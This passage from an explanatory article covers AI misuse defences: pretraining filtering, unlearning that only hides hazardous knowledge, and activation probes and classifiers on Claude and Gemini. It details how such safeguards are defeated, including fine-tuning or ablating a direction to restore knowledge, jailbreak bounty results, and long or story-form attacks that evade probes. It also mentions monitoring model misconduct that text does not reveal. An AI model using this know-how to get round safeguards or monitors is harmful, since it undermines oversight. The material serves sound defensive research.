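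*Deep Ignorance* tested this by removing text about dangerous biology before training began. A fast first check looked for key terms that a language model had drawn from about 24,000 relevant papers and documents. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. A small classifier could then review the rest, so that harmless biology stayed in. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

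Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering text about hazardous biology out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training.

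This is the strongest protection here for open-weight models, because it survives both steering and a good deal of retraining. It isn't permanent, since the 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data and a determined group could gather more. But that group would have to teach the model the subject, which requires much more data and expertise than erasing a refusal direction.

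The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the model's handling of harmful material, whatever its source. The two defences complement each other, but none of the combinations in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

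Filtering also works against only some kinds of harm. Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. But a scam email requires little more than fluent writing and some idea of what people trust. A developer can't filter those out and still have a useful model, so refusal remains necessary for harms of that kind.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

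Filtering requires training a model from scratch, which is far too expensive to repeat for each new danger. Unlearning is cheaper because it fine-tunes an already trained model until the model can no longer answer questions on a hazardous subject. If this actually removed the knowledge, a developer could release open weights without much concern about refusal features.

Researchers have long had reason to doubt that training can make refusal survive interference with its features. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods. The knowledge came back so quickly that it was probably never removed. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available unlearned models and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge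 instead of removing it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models after unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from WMDP. When the models had to name the letter of the right option, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the unlearning looked complete. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

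A model can sometimes guess the right answer from its wording without knowing the subject, so this test may overstate how much knowledge remains. The evidence from inside the models avoids this problem. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour put some of the suppressed answers back in first place, which could not have happened if the knowledge had gone.

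Shone and Dunlap found that the methods hid it in two ways. Some in effect installed a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's computation. These included the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test. Others let the computation run until the answer had nearly formed, then blocked it in the last layers by raising the activity of certain neurons to between 3 and 50 times its former level, or hundreds of times in one case.

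Two of the unlearning methods hid knowledge in a way that had the same weakness as refusal. They shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Someone with such a model's parameters could undo much of the unlearning the same way Arditi and colleagues undid refusal.

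Hiding dangerous knowledge without removing it may be good enough for a hosted model, whose users can't change its neurons. For open weights, a low score on dangerous questions is weak evidence of safety unless the developer has also tried and failed to recover the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't show that every method fails, since the same test didn't find remaining knowledge in nine of the 23 models, though it could have missed it.

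Anthropic is also working on a method between filtering and unlearning. It announced the method on its *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026 as a way to train a model so that dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, collects in separate modules. A developer can switch a module off for most users and on for others, such as vetted biologists. In principle, the developer could also publish the model without the module, so people who download it would have no module to switch back on.

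Anthropic has not tried the method at the scale of its largest models or used it in Claude. Its tests measured how well the model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, a problem that would affect filtering just as much.

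## Do these features work better as a detector than as a switch?

Reading a feature is easier than steering with it, because a detector only needs a value that is reliably higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Steering also requires the later layers to respond to the changed value as the engineer intends, often at strengths that ordinary text never produces. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe for Falcon-Mamba, for example, was good enough for detection but not for steering.

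A detector also doesn't change how the model generates its reply, whereas clamping the refusal feature at 10 lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by ten points. If the detector fires, the developer can block the reply, run a slower and more accurate check, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. A false alarm that only leads to a second check takes a little computing time, and the user need not notice it.

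Detectors can catch requests that the model fails to refuse, because the model may still represent a disguised request as harmful after accepting it.

### Training a probe

The most common detector is a linear probe, which turns an activation x into a probability of harm:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts any score s into a number between 0 and 1. To find w and b, developers record the model's activations on prompts that people or other models have labelled as harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). They then minimise

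loss = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

In the earlier toy example, the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless one is (1, 1). With w = (2, 0) and b = −4, their scores are 2 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Probes take very little extra compute because the model has already computed x. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

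A probe gives a score for each token, and a single freak score shouldn't block a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. When the probe is in use, they replace this with a running average, which requires storing only one number:

m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1)

Suppose α is 0.1 and every token so far has scored −2. One token with a score of 6 raises the running average only to −1.2, but ten such tokens in a row raise it to about 3.2.

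Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for an innocent opening towards an intermediate value, because the same opening appears in both harmful and harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's loss in proportion to e raised to its averaged score. The probe can then give the innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. In their tests, more attacks got through when they left out either the averaging or the weighting.

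### Choosing the threshold

The developer still has to decide how high a score should trigger action. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set this threshold by weighting each kind of mistake. Flagging ordinary traffic gets a weight of 50, missing an attack gets 5, and flagging a harmless question about computer security gets 2. The weight for ordinary traffic is so high because nearly all traffic is harmless.

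The error rates in this example are invented. The weighted error is the weighted average of the first, second and third rates, with weights of 50, 5 and 2.

| Threshold | Ordinary requests flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 12% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 12% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 35% | 4% | 3.3% |

The developer would choose 0.8. With equal weights, 0.5 would come out best, and the service would flag 3 of every 100 ordinary requests.

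Anthropic instead starts from an acceptable refusal rate. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Probes on Claude

Anthropic's first classifiers for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were separate language models that read prompts and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that these classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being protected.

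The 2026 system combines the two approaches. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a low threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. This meets the standard from the earlier illustration, in which 1 request in 1,000 was harmful and the gate had to wrongly fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. But the system covers only a few kinds of weapon, and real requests for help with those are probably much rarer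 than 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
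| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest system in the table adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, if the oldest added about 24%, as the first published version did. The reduction in refusals is less impressive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two-classifier system refused less than the one with the probe.

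### Probes on Gemini

Google has also put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash probes that read only the user's input. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including harmful requests surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. For comparison, they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify each prompt.

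| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
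| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The simplest probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages scores over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a few harmful tokens. For example, if 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt are harmful and score 5, and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest running average fixes this but gives long prompts many more chances to cause a false alarm. If each short stretch of harmless text independently had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a prompt with 900,000 stretches would trigger an alarm about 59% of the time. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe that used the highest running average flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

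The probe selected for further work is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an average at each position with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest result. This works on long prompts even though the probe wasn't trained on any. Training a similar probe directly on them gave slightly better results overall but cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, missed about half as many of each. Kramár and colleagues combined the two detectors by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either detector alone. In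 a separate cost comparison, a combination of the two cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. It also had a lower error, but the uncertainty is wide enough that this improvement could be due to chance.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Real use can differ from a probe's training data in more ways than prompt length. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a small neural network on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful texts caught. The network scored 99.1% on WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak attempts, but only 82.7% on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless text. With only 12.6 million parameters, it came close to three separate safety classifiers of 7 billion parameters each, which scored 84.4 to 89.9% on BeaverTails. But a developer who had tested it only on WildJailbreak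 would have badly overestimated how well it works on other data.

A probe sometimes reacts more to alarming words than to a harmful request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined this by training probes in four open models on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, while a classifier that read only the words scored 0.73.

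On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the same probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the word classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. A probe with that error rate would be a poor basis for refusals, but it could still serve as a first filter in a domain where few people send such prompts.

### SAE features, neurons and plain probes

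In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes using SAE features detected harmful intent less well than plain linear probes trained on raw activations. They trained both kinds on prompts with some jailbreaks and tested them on prompts with new ones, where the linear probes were nearly perfect. The SAE probes had seemed likely to generalise better, because a probe that uses only a few understandable features might be less prone to picking up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as their formatting. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

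A plain probe can use the reconstruction residual and an SAE probe can't, which may explain some of the difference between them. Changes to the residual undid Cui and colleagues' refusal clamp, so ignoring it may also weaken a detector.

Other comparisons are more favourable to SAEs. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers for bioweapons text could do about as well with SAE features as with raw activations, and better in a few situations, but they called raw activations a strong baseline that added much less complexity. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE features beat raw activations when the detector used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. The Gemini results show that how a detector combines information across tokens can greatly affect its performance,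 so some of the disagreement may come from that choice rather than from SAEs. A developer with labelled examples should probably start with a plain probe on raw activations and use SAE features only if they do better on held-out prompts.

The "nearly perfect" result also applies only to the test that Smith and colleagues used. In the later Gemini study, a linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 70% of attacks using published jailbreaks.

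A developer may have no labelled examples of a new kind of harm. Detectors built from single neurons could be used until the developer has collected enough examples to train a probe. Shone and Dunlap built such detectors from neurons in open-weight models, choosing the neurons by the text that makes them fire and by what they add to the output. These detectors generally found harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

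### Detecting an error and correcting it

A model can hold the information needed for a good answer without using it, and steering may not be able to make the model use it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5 7B's answers identified 45% of the hazards, but a linear probe on its activations separated the hazardous cases from the others with an AUC of 0.982.

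Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the 79 cases that the model had missed. Clamping the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards changed none of the 79 and none of the 65 correct answers. The best method in this model added a direction computed from the difference between hazards the model had reported and hazards it had missed. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the missed cases (24%) but made 4 of the correct answers wrong.

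The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The software looked for keywords in the answers and missed many sensible warnings. An improved version put the model's detection rate at 73%, and by that count roughly half of the 79 "errors" needed no correction. The probe's task was also easier than it looks. Two thirds of the cases a doctor wrote were hazards, compared with 6% of the real patient messages, so a probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have reached an AUC of about 0.83.

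The complete failure of the SAE features is weak evidence too. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only about 63,000 tokens, while the Phi-3 Mini SAE was trained on about two billion. They also clamped its features at no more than twice their average activation on correctly detected hazards, which is probably well below the strengths Templeton and colleagues usually needed.

Still, detection worked better than correction, as it had with REINS-Gate. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. For harmful requests, the system doesn't need a correction because it can return a fixed refusal.

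### Getting past several layers

Attackers may be able to shape a model's activations so that the detector gives a harmful request a low score. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Like a clamp, a probe protects only hosted models, because anyone with the parameters of an open-weight model can run it without the probe.

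The usual reply is that an attacker has to get past every layer at once, which is harder if the layers fail on different inputs. For two detectors that can each block a request,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 1% of attacks. If B misses half of the attacks that A misses, both miss 5%. If they make the same mistakes, the second detector catches no additional attacks.

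Cunningham and colleagues found some direct evidence that a probe makes different mistakes from a text classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. But nobody had written those attacks to defeat the combination.

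Tests of the complete system are more informative, though they found few vulnerabilities. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. They would have found about 1.7 if it had been as vulnerable as the system with two text classifiers. If it had been as vulnerable as the oldest system, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests therefore show that the probe greatly reduced the compute the defence needs with no obvious loss of protection, but they are weak evidence that it made the defence stronger. The absence of a complete jailbreak is not conclusive either, because expert testers outside the bounty programme did find attacks that worked across most questions on the system with two text classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools.

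On Claude, the classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the first threshold has to be low enough that the probe doesn't screen out attacks before the classifier can check them. Harmlessness training is more independent because it applies to every request, whether or not the probe escalates it. But the probe reads the same activations that the model's refusals depend on, so a single disguise could weaken both. Cunningham and colleagues measured how the probe's mistakes relate to those of the classifiers, but didn't measure how they relate to the model's failures to refuse.

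Safety layers that read only text may become less useful for some purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants to monitor activations more because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey is mainly concerned with misconduct by the model itself, which its text may not reveal. A probe for such misconduct would need different training examples from a probe for harmful requests.

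Attackers' tools are improving too. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company aimed to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and marked the goal as met in October. The 1,736 hours that people spent attacking the probe-equipped system are therefore no longer the hardest test available.
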